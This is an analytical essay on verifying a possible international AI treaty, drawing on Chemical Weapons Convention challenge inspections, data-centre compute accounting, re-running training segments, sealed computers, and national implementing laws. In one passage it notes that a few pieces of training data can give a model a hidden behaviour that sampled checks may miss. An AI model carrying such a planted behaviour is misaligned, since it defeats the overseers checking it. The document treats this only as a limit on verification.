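The Convention addresses secret sites through challenge inspections. Any State Party can demand one at any site in another's territory, declared or not, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused government can't refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. No government has ever requested one, even over Syria or the Novichok attacks. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm which poison had been used, but did not demand an inspection in Russia.

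Bertha argues that challenge inspections become harder to use the longer they go unused. The first one would attract enormous attention, and if the inspectors found too little evidence to reach a clear conclusion, the procedure could lose its credibility. The OPCW cannot start a challenge inspection itself. Speaking about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan in March 2026, its Director-General said that the Secretariat had no authority to act on its own initiative. An AI agreement would also need a way to investigate undeclared sites, and it would be more likely to work if inspectors could start some enquiries without waiting for one government to publicly accuse another.

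## What could inspectors check at a data centre without seeing company secrets?

Inspectors at the ink factory can look into the blending tank and weigh the drums, but the chips in a data centre look the same whether they are forecasting the weather or training a frontier model. The most valuable thing in the building may be a file of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies that file has the model, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips had been doing without getting a copy of it.

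Each step of a chemical inspection has a rough counterpart.

| At a chemical plant | At a data centre | Secrets at risk | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touring the site | Counting chips and reading serial numbers | Layout and security of the building | Escorts, an agreed route, or taking selected chips to a neutral place |
| Looking at process lines | Measuring power and network traffic | Pace of the company's research, customers' data | Sealed meters that keep only agreed readings |
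| Checking production records | Checking job logs | Customers' names, project plans | Code names for customers and projects |
| Testing a chemical sample | Re-running a sample of the recorded work | Weights, training data, code | A sealed computer that answers only yes or no |

### Counting the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an inspection scheme for large training runs that later proposals build on. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from an international chip registry and ask the company to produce those chips. A matching number would show that the company hasn't secretly resold the chip. The inspectors would also check the chips for tampering.

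A company that didn't want inspectors in its halls could remove the storage drives from the selected servers and send them to a neutral site. Chemical companies can't do the same with their reactors. But inspectors who never enter the building can't tell whether it has a hall they weren't told about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspections in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Inspectors would check the building's design, including during construction, to make sure it had no hidden rooms.

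Governments might object to revealing where their data centres are, but Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that they have already disclosed more sensitive locations. Nearly all countries disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker is more cautious about letting inspectors examine the chips themselves, and wants engineers to first develop ways of doing so that protect private data.

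### Reading the meters

A data centre's electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing it has done. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that energy use can be converted to FLOP, but perhaps only precisely enough to reveal large violations.

Electricity use can give only a rough estimate of how much computing a data centre has done. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained at Gensyn, a computing company, using software designed for checking rather than speed. The chips drew about half their maximum power on average but did useful work at only about 5% of their rated speed, compared with 27% for ordinary software on the same machines. An inspector who assumed ordinary efficiency would have greatly overestimated the computing. Electricity use is better for setting an upper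 limit, because even the most efficient software can do only so much with a given amount of power.

Sensors closer to the chips would give inspectors more information. RAND's paper describes three warning signs: declared work that takes longer than it should, chips that draw more power than that work needs, and a pattern of sensor readings that doesn't match the declared work. To keep errors small, inspectors might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

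Inspectors could also measure the traffic between chips. A large training run spreads a model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so its traffic should look different from that of many small, separate jobs. A device called a network tap would copy a random sample of the traffic to compare with the declared work. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips, according to Baker and colleagues. Simpler ones would capture only part of the traffic. A tap is useless on encrypted traffic unless the company shares the key, which would expose its own data and its customers'.

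The company would worry about what else these devices recorded. RAND proposes that both sides agree on one simple, published design and dismantle a random sample of the devices to check that nobody has added anything. The devices would have no internet connection.

Even meters that work as intended can reveal a lot over time. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a series of summary readings could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine the readings with satellite images and job advertisements, then analyse them again years later with better AI. This is a good reason to delete readings once inspectors have finished with them, much as British officials make chemical inspectors erase their hard drives.

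### Balancing the chip-hours

A job log records which customer or team used which chips, and for how long. Providers already need this information to schedule work and send bills. Inspectors could use it for a calculation like the ink factory's material balance, with chip-hours in place of tonnes. For 100,000 chips over 90 days, the total is:

100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 216 million chip-hours

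Suppose the logged jobs add up to 205 million chip-hours. The remaining 11 million, about 5%, could be idle time. Donaghy and colleagues lost about 6% of their 29.5 days to failures and other engineering problems, so a gap of this size would not be unusual. But if the chips had been working during those hours at 40% of a rated 10^15 operations a second, they could have done about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold. Power readings could help inspectors tell whether the chips were idle.

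*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method it calls "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator tries to show that there are too few unexplained chip-hours for a violation. The paper concludes that this would be difficult to prove to a determined sceptic, especially as training becomes more efficient and easier to spread over several sites.

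The log is also the company's own account of what it did. A chemical inspector who doubts the paperwork can ask for a sample from the tank, and Shavit's re-running method would give AI inspectors a similar check.

### Repeating a sample of the work

The re-running method relies on digital fingerprints (hashes), which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. Changing one digit of a file gives a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. A company can therefore hand over the fingerprint of a secret file today and prove later that it has not altered the file.

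Shavit's scheme works like this:

1. During training, software built into each chip pauses it at random moments and fingerprints the part of the model's weights in its memory. Inspectors can later read these fingerprints.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including its settings, the training data in the order used, and copies of all the weights saved at regular intervals. It gives the inspectors only fingerprints of this record.
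3. The inspectors choose some segments of the run at random. A segment is the training between one saved copy of the weights and the next.
4. The developer loads the files for those segments into a sealed computer that both sides trust. The computer confirms that the files match the fingerprints.
5. Starting from the first saved copy, the computer repeats the training and compares its result with the second copy.
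6. The computer tells the inspectors whether the two agree.

Agreement shows that the recorded data and settings lead from one copy of the weights to the next. The fingerprints from the chips connect the record to the machines in the building. Without them, an accurate record might describe a different training run.

Shavit adapted the method from "proof of learning", which other researchers had proposed in 2021 to let developers prove they had trained a model. A treaty inspector has a harder job, because the developer knows the true history of the run and a government with a lot at stake might spend more on a false record than the training cost. Researchers had already found ways to fool the original method, and Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem.

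Random selection keeps the work manageable. Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the record is false for 100 of them. An inspector who repeats one segment chosen at random has a 90% chance of missing the false records. With 22 segments, that chance falls to about 0.9^22, or 10%. The inspector could therefore have about a 90% chance of finding a false record after repeating only 2.2% of the training.

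| False segments out of 1,000 | Segments to check for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 22 |
| 10 | 205 |
| 1 | 900 |

If a frontier run took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, checking 2.2% of it would take 1,000 chips more than six months at 40% of their capacity. The developer could reduce that time by saving the model's weights ten times as often, which would divide the run into 10,000 shorter segments. If a tenth of them were false, the inspector would still need only 22 checks, which would take the same chips less than three weeks. But the developer would have to store ten times as many copies of the weights, and Shavit notes that each copy may take up terabytes.

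The last row of the table describes a more serious problem. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few pieces of training data can give a model a hidden behaviour, so a check that covers only part of the run may miss them. Re-running is well suited to finding out whether a company has misdescribed a large part of its training, but it can't show that every detail of the record is true.

### Getting the same answer twice

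Repeating the training is harder than it sounds, because computers round their results and the order of the sums affects the rounding. For example, a calculator that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips do huge numbers of such sums in parallel, and different chips do them in different orders, so the results of two runs will slowly diverge even if nobody cheats.

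Repeated runs of a finished model can also give different results. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 4 of 20 comparisons between runs of the same model on the same input did not match exactly. Inspectors could accept near matches, but they would then have to decide how much difference was innocent. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper from the developers of a commercial checking system, argues that even one differing bit makes it hard to tell an honest disagreement from a dishonest one.

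Gensyn's Open-1B is the most complete attempt to solve this. Its software makes every chip do the sums in the same order and round them the same way. Anyone can download the model's records, repeat any single training step on a home graphics card or an Apple computer, and expect exactly the same result. Gensyn also published a fingerprint for every step so that volunteers could divide the checking.

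Ordinary software was about five times as fast as Gensyn's system on the same 48 chips, and nearly seven times as fast when the system was also fingerprinting every step. Gensyn expects to remove most of the slowdown from fingerprinting. Shavit thought that companies would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than 20%, and a fivefold slowdown is an overhead of 400%. Open-1B is also small, trained with roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or one 2,500th of the EU's threshold. Gensyn published all the data and weights, so the project didn't test whether the method can protect a secret.

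Cryptographers are working on a way to check a calculation without re-running it. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove mathematically that it did a calculation as claimed, while revealing nothing else about it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies this to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The developer publishes fingerprints of the data, the starting weights and the finished model, along with a proof that the finished model was produced from that data and those weights.

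*Seal, Then Sample* describes a system that uses cryptography and random selection to prove how a model produced an answer. In a test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the system divided the calculation into 163 pieces and proved five of them. Producing the proof took over 19 hours, including more than five hours of preparation. An ordinary processor then checked it in 46 seconds without access to the model's weights. The system does not prove the full training of a frontier model, a task for which Shavit dismissed cryptographic proofs as too inefficient in 2023.

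### A computer that both sides trust

The sealed computer would have to satisfy both the inspectors and the company, who distrust each other. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement with an inner and an outer room. The inspectors supply the machines in the inner room and guard them against tampering. The company controls the outer room, where it blocks radio signals and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. It also supervises everything the inspectors do with the machines.

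If the sealed computer is on the company's premises, the weights can stay there too, but inspectors may find it harder to trust a machine that remains in the company's building when they leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Chinese inspectors checking an American company would want to repeat its work on the same type of chip, but an American firm probably designed that chip. They could imitate it on hardware they trusted, but an expert whom RAND interviewed said this would take around 10,000 times as much computing.

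Another option is confidential computing, a security feature of some existing chips. The company and the inspectors both supply encrypted data, and the chip runs only a program that both have approved in advance. It then signs the result to show where it came from. This would also protect the inspectors' secrets, such as test questions about weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. But according to RAND's paper, present chips probably could not resist a hostile government. Intel counted 55 flaws that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology and a related one.

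Restricting the computer to yes-or-no answers protects the weights very well. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most a thousand bits, less than one ten-billionth of the file. The same limit protects training data and code from being copied.

A sealed computer gives less protection to facts that are valuable in themselves. Even a yes or no answer to "Did this run exceed 10^26 FLOP?" would be useful to a competitor. The two sides would have to agree on the questions beforehand, much as chemical inspectors can set their software to show only matches with a library of scheduled chemicals. Like that software, the computer would never reveal anything odd outside the agreed scope, whereas an inspector who notices a blast wall in a factory can ask what it is for. Letting inspectors ask the computer follow-up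 questions would help, but would put secrets at greater risk.

Inspections would also need to protect the secrets of a cloud provider's customers. The provider can show inspectors its own job logs, but it usually lacks the record needed to repeat a customer's training. The customer would have to load that record directly into the sealed computer, which would also keep the provider from seeing it.

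Researchers disagree about how much these methods can achieve. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is an Oxford study of the problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a scheme that demonstrates compliance while both sides keep their most important secrets. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is optimistic that new tools could achieve this. Daley calls it conjecture when the opponent is a government, and adds that better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. Daley has the stronger case for now, because Open-1B had no secrets to protect and the British trial involved a cooperative company.

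### Which tools are ready

Inspectors today could use only some of these methods. RAND's assessment dates from July 2025, and Open-1B and *Seal, Then Sample* are the main advances since then among the tools below.

| Tool | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Serial numbers on the chips | A worldwide registry of owners |
| Power measurements | Ordinary electricity meters | Agreed sensors near the chips, and reliable ways to interpret them |
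| Job logs | Providers' own records | An independent check on their accuracy |
| Network taps | Designs and proposals | Agreed devices, and a proven way to analyse the traffic |
| Weight fingerprints made by chips | A proposal | Chips with trustworthy software to make them |
| Re-running | A public demonstration on a small model | An affordable version for large, secret models |
| Proofs without re-running | Experiments with model outputs and fine-tuning | A practical version for frontier training |
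| Confidential computing | Chips on sale and a trial | Security that rival governments would trust |
| Sealed computer trusted by both sides | A proposal | A working example |

The simplest method is to interview staff, as chemical inspectors do. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower protections among the methods governments could introduce soonest. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. A company would find it hard to make so many people tell the same false story, though it might let only a few of them know what it was hiding. Interviews will also become less useful if AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people know what a company is training.

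### How much, what kind and how dangerous

Inspectors could most easily check how much computing a data centre did. They could estimate this from chip counts, job logs and electricity readings, none of which exposes the model's weights.

Inspectors would find it much harder to establish what kind of work the chips did. Power and traffic may show whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions, but according to RAND's paper, such measurements are too coarse to identify a particular type of training. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell from a chip whether it was training a model or simulating the climate. To go further, inspectors need the developer's record and a sealed computer that can check it. They could then search the training data for prohibited material, such as code for breaking into computers. These further checks would require most of the tools that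 don't yet exist.

Checking whether the model is dangerous is harder still, because even with perfect access, a model could show no dangerous capabilities in any test and still be dangerous. The sealed computer could confirm that the model under test was the one the company had trained, which would be useful if a company might otherwise submit a less dangerous version. It could also keep the test questions and the weights secret. But people would still have to write the tests, and Al Ramiah and colleagues object that tests for dangerous capabilities can't find types of failure that nobody has thought of.

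## Who stands between a company and the international inspectors?

The host government stands between a company and the international inspectors, because the Convention binds only governments. National officials have to demand the company's figures, give the inspectors access to its site and punish anyone who obstructs them. Article VII of the Convention requires each State Party to pass the laws that make this possible.

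### The laws each country needs

Each State Party must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory, and for its citizens abroad, to break the treaty's bans. It must also set up a National Authority and tell the OPCW what laws it has passed, according to *Information About the Convention*, a page by India's National Authority. A country with declarable plants must also give officials the power to collect declarations, license the makers of Schedule 1 chemicals, protect commercial secrets, admit inspectors and require plant staff to help the inspectors.

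Copying the treaty's broad definitions into criminal law can lead to local crimes being prosecuted as chemical weapons offences. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who had had an affair with her husband. The woman burnt her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and in 2014 the US Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such a local crime. If an AI treaty defined offences by purpose, national courts would face similar questions about which crimes it covered.

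According to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 63 of the 193 States Parties did not have laws covering all the basic measures on 31 July 2025. Of these, 36 had laws covering some of the measures and 27 had reported no legislation. Every State Party except Somalia had a National Authority, so dozens of countries had the office but lacked some of the laws it should apply.

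Even fewer States Parties, 118, reported full powers to get inspectors into plants, up from 95 in 2013. Many of the others have no plants they must declare, so the gap matters less than it seems, although a challenge inspection could take place anywhere. The figures also depend on what governments choose to report, and only nine of the 27 countries without reported laws answered the OPCW's latest request for information.

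National laws also lag behind changes to the treaty. Five years after the Novichok listings took effect, the OPCW could confirm that 82 countries had brought them into national law or needed no new law. Some countries copy the schedules into their own legislation, while others refer to the Convention's annex. National AI laws would do better to refer to a treaty's compute threshold than to copy it, particularly if the threshold fell every year. Otherwise parliaments could still be debating one threshold when the next took effect.

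### Consent and warrants in the United States

The State Department is the US National Authority. When the OPCW announces an inspection, the department notifies the company in writing. At the same time, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks whether the company consents and whether it wants help preparing. BIS then leads the "host team", the American officials who accompany the inspectors.

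BIS does not lead at sites that the Departments of War and Energy own or lease. That exception would matter more for AI, since the Department of Energy owns some of the country's largest supercomputers.

Congress set the rules for inspections in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, now part of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. An owner may refuse consent "for any reason or no reason". The government must then ask a judge for an administrative warrant, which requires no suspicion of a crime. Officials swear that the site must report under the Act, that the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures, and that the visit respects the limits on frequency and length. If their statement covers the required points, the judge must promptly issue the warrant. The company normally has no part in the hearing.

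Refusing consent therefore gains a company little more than a short delay and a document that sets the scope of the search. Once an inspection is legally authorised, wilfully refusing entry or obstructing the inspectors is illegal.

Deciding whose consent counts would be harder at a data centre, because the Act allows the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge to give it, and these may be different companies. Congress would have to say whether a cloud provider could admit inspectors over its customer's objection.

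The Act also excludes research data, personnel data, and sales data other than shipment data from inspections, unless the Convention requires them. Most of this information is irrelevant to whether a factory has diverted thiodiglycol. In an AI inspection, however, a customer's name is sales data and the record of a training run is research data, so the same exclusions would withhold much of what the inspectors came to check.

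American companies get two useful protections. For some sites, the United States and the OPCW negotiate an agreement that lists which areas, records and computers are open to inspection and which are not. The company isn't a party to the agreement, but the U.S. Code lets the owner observe the talks as far as practicable.

A company can also sue the US government over harm that the inspectors cause, because Congress waived the government's immunity. The attorney general may in turn sue a foreign nation that refuses to reimburse the United States. These suits partly make up for the OPCW's exemption from liability. The sums could be much larger in AI, where an inspector who leaked a frontier model's weights might destroy an asset worth billions of dollars.

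### The exemptions that Congress added

Under the U.S. Code, the president may refuse an inspection of any American facility after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. No president is known to have used this power, but it conflicts with the Convention's rule that no government may refuse a challenge inspection, an idea the United States itself proposed in 1984.

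For a challenge inspection, unlike a routine one, the US government needs a criminal search warrant if the owner does not consent. To get one, it must show a judge probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law. The accusing country's evidence might be too weak for that, or too secret to share. An American court could then block an inspection that the treaty requires the United States to accept.

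The Act also forbids sending samples to laboratories outside the country. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, written before the Act passed, argued against such exemptions. It noted that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's protections for secrets, and that analysis at OPCW-certified laboratories might be crucial to determining whether a country had cheated. The United States has had approved laboratories of its own, so samples can still be analyzed, but other governments must trust an American laboratory's findings about an American plant.

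The main objection to these exemptions is that a government with something to hide could pass the same law and cite the American text as its model. If Syria had refused to let samples leave the country, the inspectors who found a Schedule 2 chemical at a military research centre in 2018 would have had to rely on the equipment they had brought with them.

International law doesn't let a country use its own legislation as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but that rule doesn't get inspectors into a building when they are refused entry. The Convention forbids reservations (formal statements that a country won't be bound by part of a treaty) to its articles, but Congress achieved a similar effect through domestic law. An AI treaty should state who may refuse an inspection and what happens after a refusal, since each country will otherwise decide for itself.

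The ban on sending samples abroad would do less damage in AI than the president's power to refuse inspections. Inspectors could re-run part of a training run on a sealed computer inside the country, so no weights would need to cross a border. A national security refusal would be much easier to misuse, because many frontier developers also work for their country's armed forces or intelligence agencies, and a president could plausibly cite that work to refuse an inspection at almost any large data centre.

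### Britain and India

British and Indian law is more direct about a company's duties. Under Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals must supply information and admit OPCW inspectors. The British National Authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. In India, refusing, delaying or obstructing an inspection is an offence. India's National Authority CWC acknowledges the OPCW's inspection notice within an hour and sends escort officers ahead to help the plant prepare. The Indian bill's stated aims, in the legal database Indian Kanoon, make the Authority responsible for both protecting confidential information and checking that declarations are accurate.

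### A shield that can also be a filter

Those two responsibilities can conflict. A company is more likely to explain its secrets to its own government than to a foreign inspector, and the government can use that knowledge to find a way for the inspectors to do their check without learning the secrets. It can also use the law to compel a company that won't cooperate.

The officials who know where a company's secret processes are also know where any violation is. In the United States, the leader of the host team decides whether the inspectors' requests for access are reasonable. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its aim as protecting business information and limiting disruption "while demonstrating compliance with the CWC". An office with that aim has little reason to help inspectors find a breach. In Syria, the government was supposed to help the inspectors but was hiding the weapons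 from them.

Governments would be more tempted to protect AI companies from inspectors because they see their leading ones as sources of military and economic power. Some governments also have a financial interest. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel under a deal with the Commerce Department. If the same department escorted foreign inspectors around a data centre full of Intel's chips, the inspectors would have reason to doubt its impartiality.

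The nuclear treaties offer a partial remedy. Under the first START treaty, the US On-Site Inspection Agency organised American inspections in Russia and escorted Russian inspectors in the United States, according to Wasil and colleagues. Staff who do both jobs learn what an inspector needs to see, and have reason to expect that they will be treated abroad as they treat visitors at home. An AI agreement could also require the host to send the other governments written reasons whenever it refused access. Those governments could then see whether refusals were recurring at one company, which would be harder to explain than a single refusal.

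### Who could play this part for AI

In late 2026 no country has an AI office with all the powers of a National Authority. Several have parts of one.

| Place | Candidate | Existing powers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bureau of Industry and Security | Licenses exports of advanced chips and enforces the rules | No general duty on developers to declare training runs |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models by agreement with developers | Cannot compel a company to take part |
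| Britain | AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement with developers | No legal power to demand data or entry |
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | Demands documents, evaluates models, and can support orders and fines | No right to enter data centres under the rules on general-purpose models |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Registers many public AI services and can require explanations of their training data | Its generative AI rules do not cover models that are never offered to the public |

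The United States could fairly easily combine its two candidates, BIS and CAISI, since both are in the Commerce Department. BIS already hosts chemical inspectors and knows the chip trade, and CAISI has people who can test a model. They would still need a law like the 1998 Act, because a company that agrees to testing this year can decline it next year.

Similarly, Britain's AI Security Institute has considerable technical experience but depends on developers' goodwill, whereas the officials who handle chemical declarations have legal powers under an Act of Parliament. The institute might lose some of that goodwill if it were given legal powers, but a National Authority can't let companies choose whether to be inspected.

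The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers on paper. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, including by accessing its source code. It can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Europe would first have to decide which government the EU's AI Office represented. Each EU country is a separate party to the Chemical Weapons Convention and has its own National Authority. An AI treaty could instead follow the nuclear arrangement, in which inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear community, work alongside IAEA inspectors.

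China's cyberspace regulator can inspect AI services and require their providers to explain the source, scale and type of their training data. But the country's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention is in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees telecommunications and promotes the technology industry. That ministry would know more about data centres than the regulator, and would be a likely candidate to do the same work for AI. China's AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions, could talk to foreign experts but has no regulatory powers.

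*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security work, with the EU's AI Act as the clearest case. Governments often regulate that work through unpublished rules, so outsiders can't tell whether any rules exist. A National Authority that inherited these exemptions could collect full declarations from civilian companies and still know nothing about military training runs.

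American states have begun to set up parts of a domestic oversight system. Illinois has legislated for outside audits of frontier developers. California requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, and New York's law takes a similar approach. These laws make companies keep records that an outsider can follow, and they create work for people who know how to check them. A federal agency could later draw on both the records and the people.

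An audit still falls short of an inspection. An auditor hired and paid by the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Auditors may also check only whether the company followed its own safety policy, so another country would learn little about whether the company complied with a treaty. U.S. states can't make treaties, so the federal government would have to adopt their audits into national law before anyone could offer the results to an international body.

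### A data centre in Malaysia

Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents 20,000 chips there to a Japanese developer for 60 days. If each chip ran at 40% of 10^15 operations a second, together they would perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. All three countries belong to an imaginary AI treaty that requires declarations above 10^25 FLOP.

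Under the Convention's rule, responsibility would fall to the country where the site is located. Malaysia, for example, declares an American-owned chemical plant on its soil, and Malaysian officials escort the inspectors. This works because the tanks, the staff and most of the records are at the plant. At the data centre, the chips are in Malaysia, but the cloud company may keep its job logs in the United States, and the engineers who understand the training run are in Japan.

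| | Malaysia | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Location of the chips | Home of the cloud company | Home of the developer |
| What it could declare | Site, chip count and power | Customer and chip-hours | Size and purpose of the training run |
| Whom it could compel | Local operator | Parent company | Developer |
| What it might miss | The purpose of the work | Chips rented from other providers | Extra chips the developer kept secret |

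Malaysia should declare the site and escort the inspectors, because only Malaysia can lawfully open the building. Japan should declare the training run, since the developer knows the run's full size even if it also rented chips elsewhere. The United States would have to make the cloud company produce its logs if the Malaysian operator couldn't. US courts can already order US providers to hand over data they control, even when they store it abroad.

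If the inspectors found an undeclared run, Malaysia would be responsible for a false site declaration and Japan for the missing training declaration. The United States would be responsible if it had failed to make the cloud company cooperate. Each government could blame another for the missing information, so the treaty would need to require one of them to answer first. Malaysia is the best choice because the inspectors would already be there and could report a missing record at once.

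The Convention's provisions on legal assistance between governments would help, but requests for evidence can take months, and the Japanese developer might finish the run first. Malaysia could avoid much of the delay by making inspection rights a condition of the cloud company's licence. The company would then have to keep copies of the relevant logs in Malaysia and refuse large customers who wouldn't accept inspection. The condition would also cover a developer from a country outside the treaty, whose government would have no duty to declare anything.

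### Certifying the regulator

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes relying even more heavily on national regulators. An international AI organisation would set standards and certify countries whose regulators enforced them, rather than certifying individual companies or models. Participating countries could restrict trade with those that failed certification, which would give governments a reason to improve their laws.

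In the Malaysian case, the international organisation would examine whether Malaysia's regulator had the staff and legal powers to oversee the data centre, instead of sending inspectors to count chips there. It would ask the same of the American and Japanese regulators. This approach would keep foreign inspectors away from company secrets and require a much smaller international staff. It would also expose gaps in national law like those in 63 members of the Convention.

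The proposal draws on bodies that already assess national regulators, including those for aviation and money laundering. Critics can point to failures in these bodies' records. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the safety approval of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did. The FAA was a respected regulator that had trusted its national champion for too long, and certifying the FAA would not have revealed the fault in the aircraft.

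The Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering, publishes a list of countries that fall short. Critics complain that poorer countries make up most of the list while powerful ones escape. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the Task Force never listed it. An AI organisation would face the same difficulty with the countries that matter most. It could credibly threaten Malaysia's certificate, but few governments could do without AI trade with the United States or China.

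The proposed certification also covers only civilian AI, and it assumes that the regulator wants to catch violations. That is often a fair assumption for ordinary safety rules, but a poor one for a treaty that limits what governments themselves may do, because the regulator works for a possible violator. Certification could be used to set how often international inspectors visit a country, with fewer visits where the regulator has a good record, but the inspectors should keep the right to enter the data centre and count the chips themselves.

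## How many inspections are needed, of which sites, and how often?

How often inspectors can enter a site depends on how many inspectors and sites there are. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors worldwide, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis for Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. In 2025 they carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. According to India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), 241 was the normal number before the COVID-19 pandemic.

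If a typical team has three people, each inspector goes on about six industry inspections a year. The same staff also search for hidden weapons in Syria, check old munitions in Europe and verify the destruction of weapons Japan abandoned in China.

### How long a plant waits for a visit

Dividing the number of sites open to inspection by the number of visits gives the average gap between visits.

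| Class | Visits in 2025 | Sites open to inspection (approximate) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 25 | 2 years |
| Schedule 2 | 49 | 200 | 4 years |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 350 | 35 years |
| OCPF | 130 | 4,200 | 32 years |

The site counts are rounded and change slightly each year, but the difference between the classes is far larger than any error in the counts. A Schedule 2 plant manager can expect several inspections in a career, while many OCPF managers will never have one. If every OCPF were equally likely to be chosen, each would have about a 3% chance of an inspection in any year and about a 73% chance of going ten years without one.

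Returning to 241 inspections a year would help only a little. In a typical year before the pandemic, about 170 of the 241 inspections were at OCPFs. At that rate, each OCPF would be inspected about once every 25 years on average.

### How the OPCW chooses

The Verification Annex has different selection rules for different classes. The Technical Secretariat decides which Schedule 2 sites to inspect, and how often, according to risk. It considers the chemical, the type of plant, the work done there and the results of earlier inspections. It must also keep the timing unpredictable.

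A computer selects Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs for inspection by weighted random draw. The weights take into account a fair geographical spread and what the Secretariat knows about each plant and its activities. For OCPFs, the annex adds proposals from governments as a third factor, but governments failed for years to agree on how this would work. A government could use such proposals to send inspectors to a rival's factories.

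No Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or OCPF site may receive more than two routine inspections a year under the rules for its class. A country also has a yearly limit on Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections combined:

maximum visits = 3 + 5% of the country's declared Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, or 20 if that is lower

| Declared Schedule 3 and OCPF sites | Maximum visits a year | Shortest possible average gap |
|---|---|---|
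| 20 | 4 | 5 years |
| 100 | 8 | 12.5 years |
| 340 | 20 | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 years |

The limit protects countries with large chemical industries from constant inspections. But it also means that a plant in a country with 1,000 sites may face a tenth of the scrutiny of an identical plant in a country with 20. This gives a company that wants to hide illegal production a reason to choose the country with more sites.

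Copying this formula would be a serious mistake in an AI agreement, because a few countries have most of the largest data centres. Suppose 30 of the world's 50 largest were in the United States. The formula would allow only four visits a year among them, so each would be inspected once every seven and a half years on average. A frontier developer could train and retire several generations of models in that time. A limit on visits to each site would still be reasonable, since it would protect companies from harassment while letting inspectors visit every site in a country.

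### The dispute over low-risk plants

OCPFs received 65% of the inspections in 2025, and governments have argued about their share since OCPF inspections began in 2000. China, India, Iran and many developing countries have said that inspections should follow a hierarchy of risk, with Schedule 1 at the top and OCPFs at the bottom. The United States and several European governments have answered that a modern plant that can switch between products may be more worrying than one that has made the same Schedule 3 chemical for decades.

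Both arguments describe real plants, because the OCPF class includes both flexible plants that make pesticide ingredients to order and plants that can make only methanol. The OPCW can learn little from the short OCPF declaration about which kind a plant is. Adding a few questions to the declaration would probably reduce wasted visits more than further argument about each class's share of inspections.

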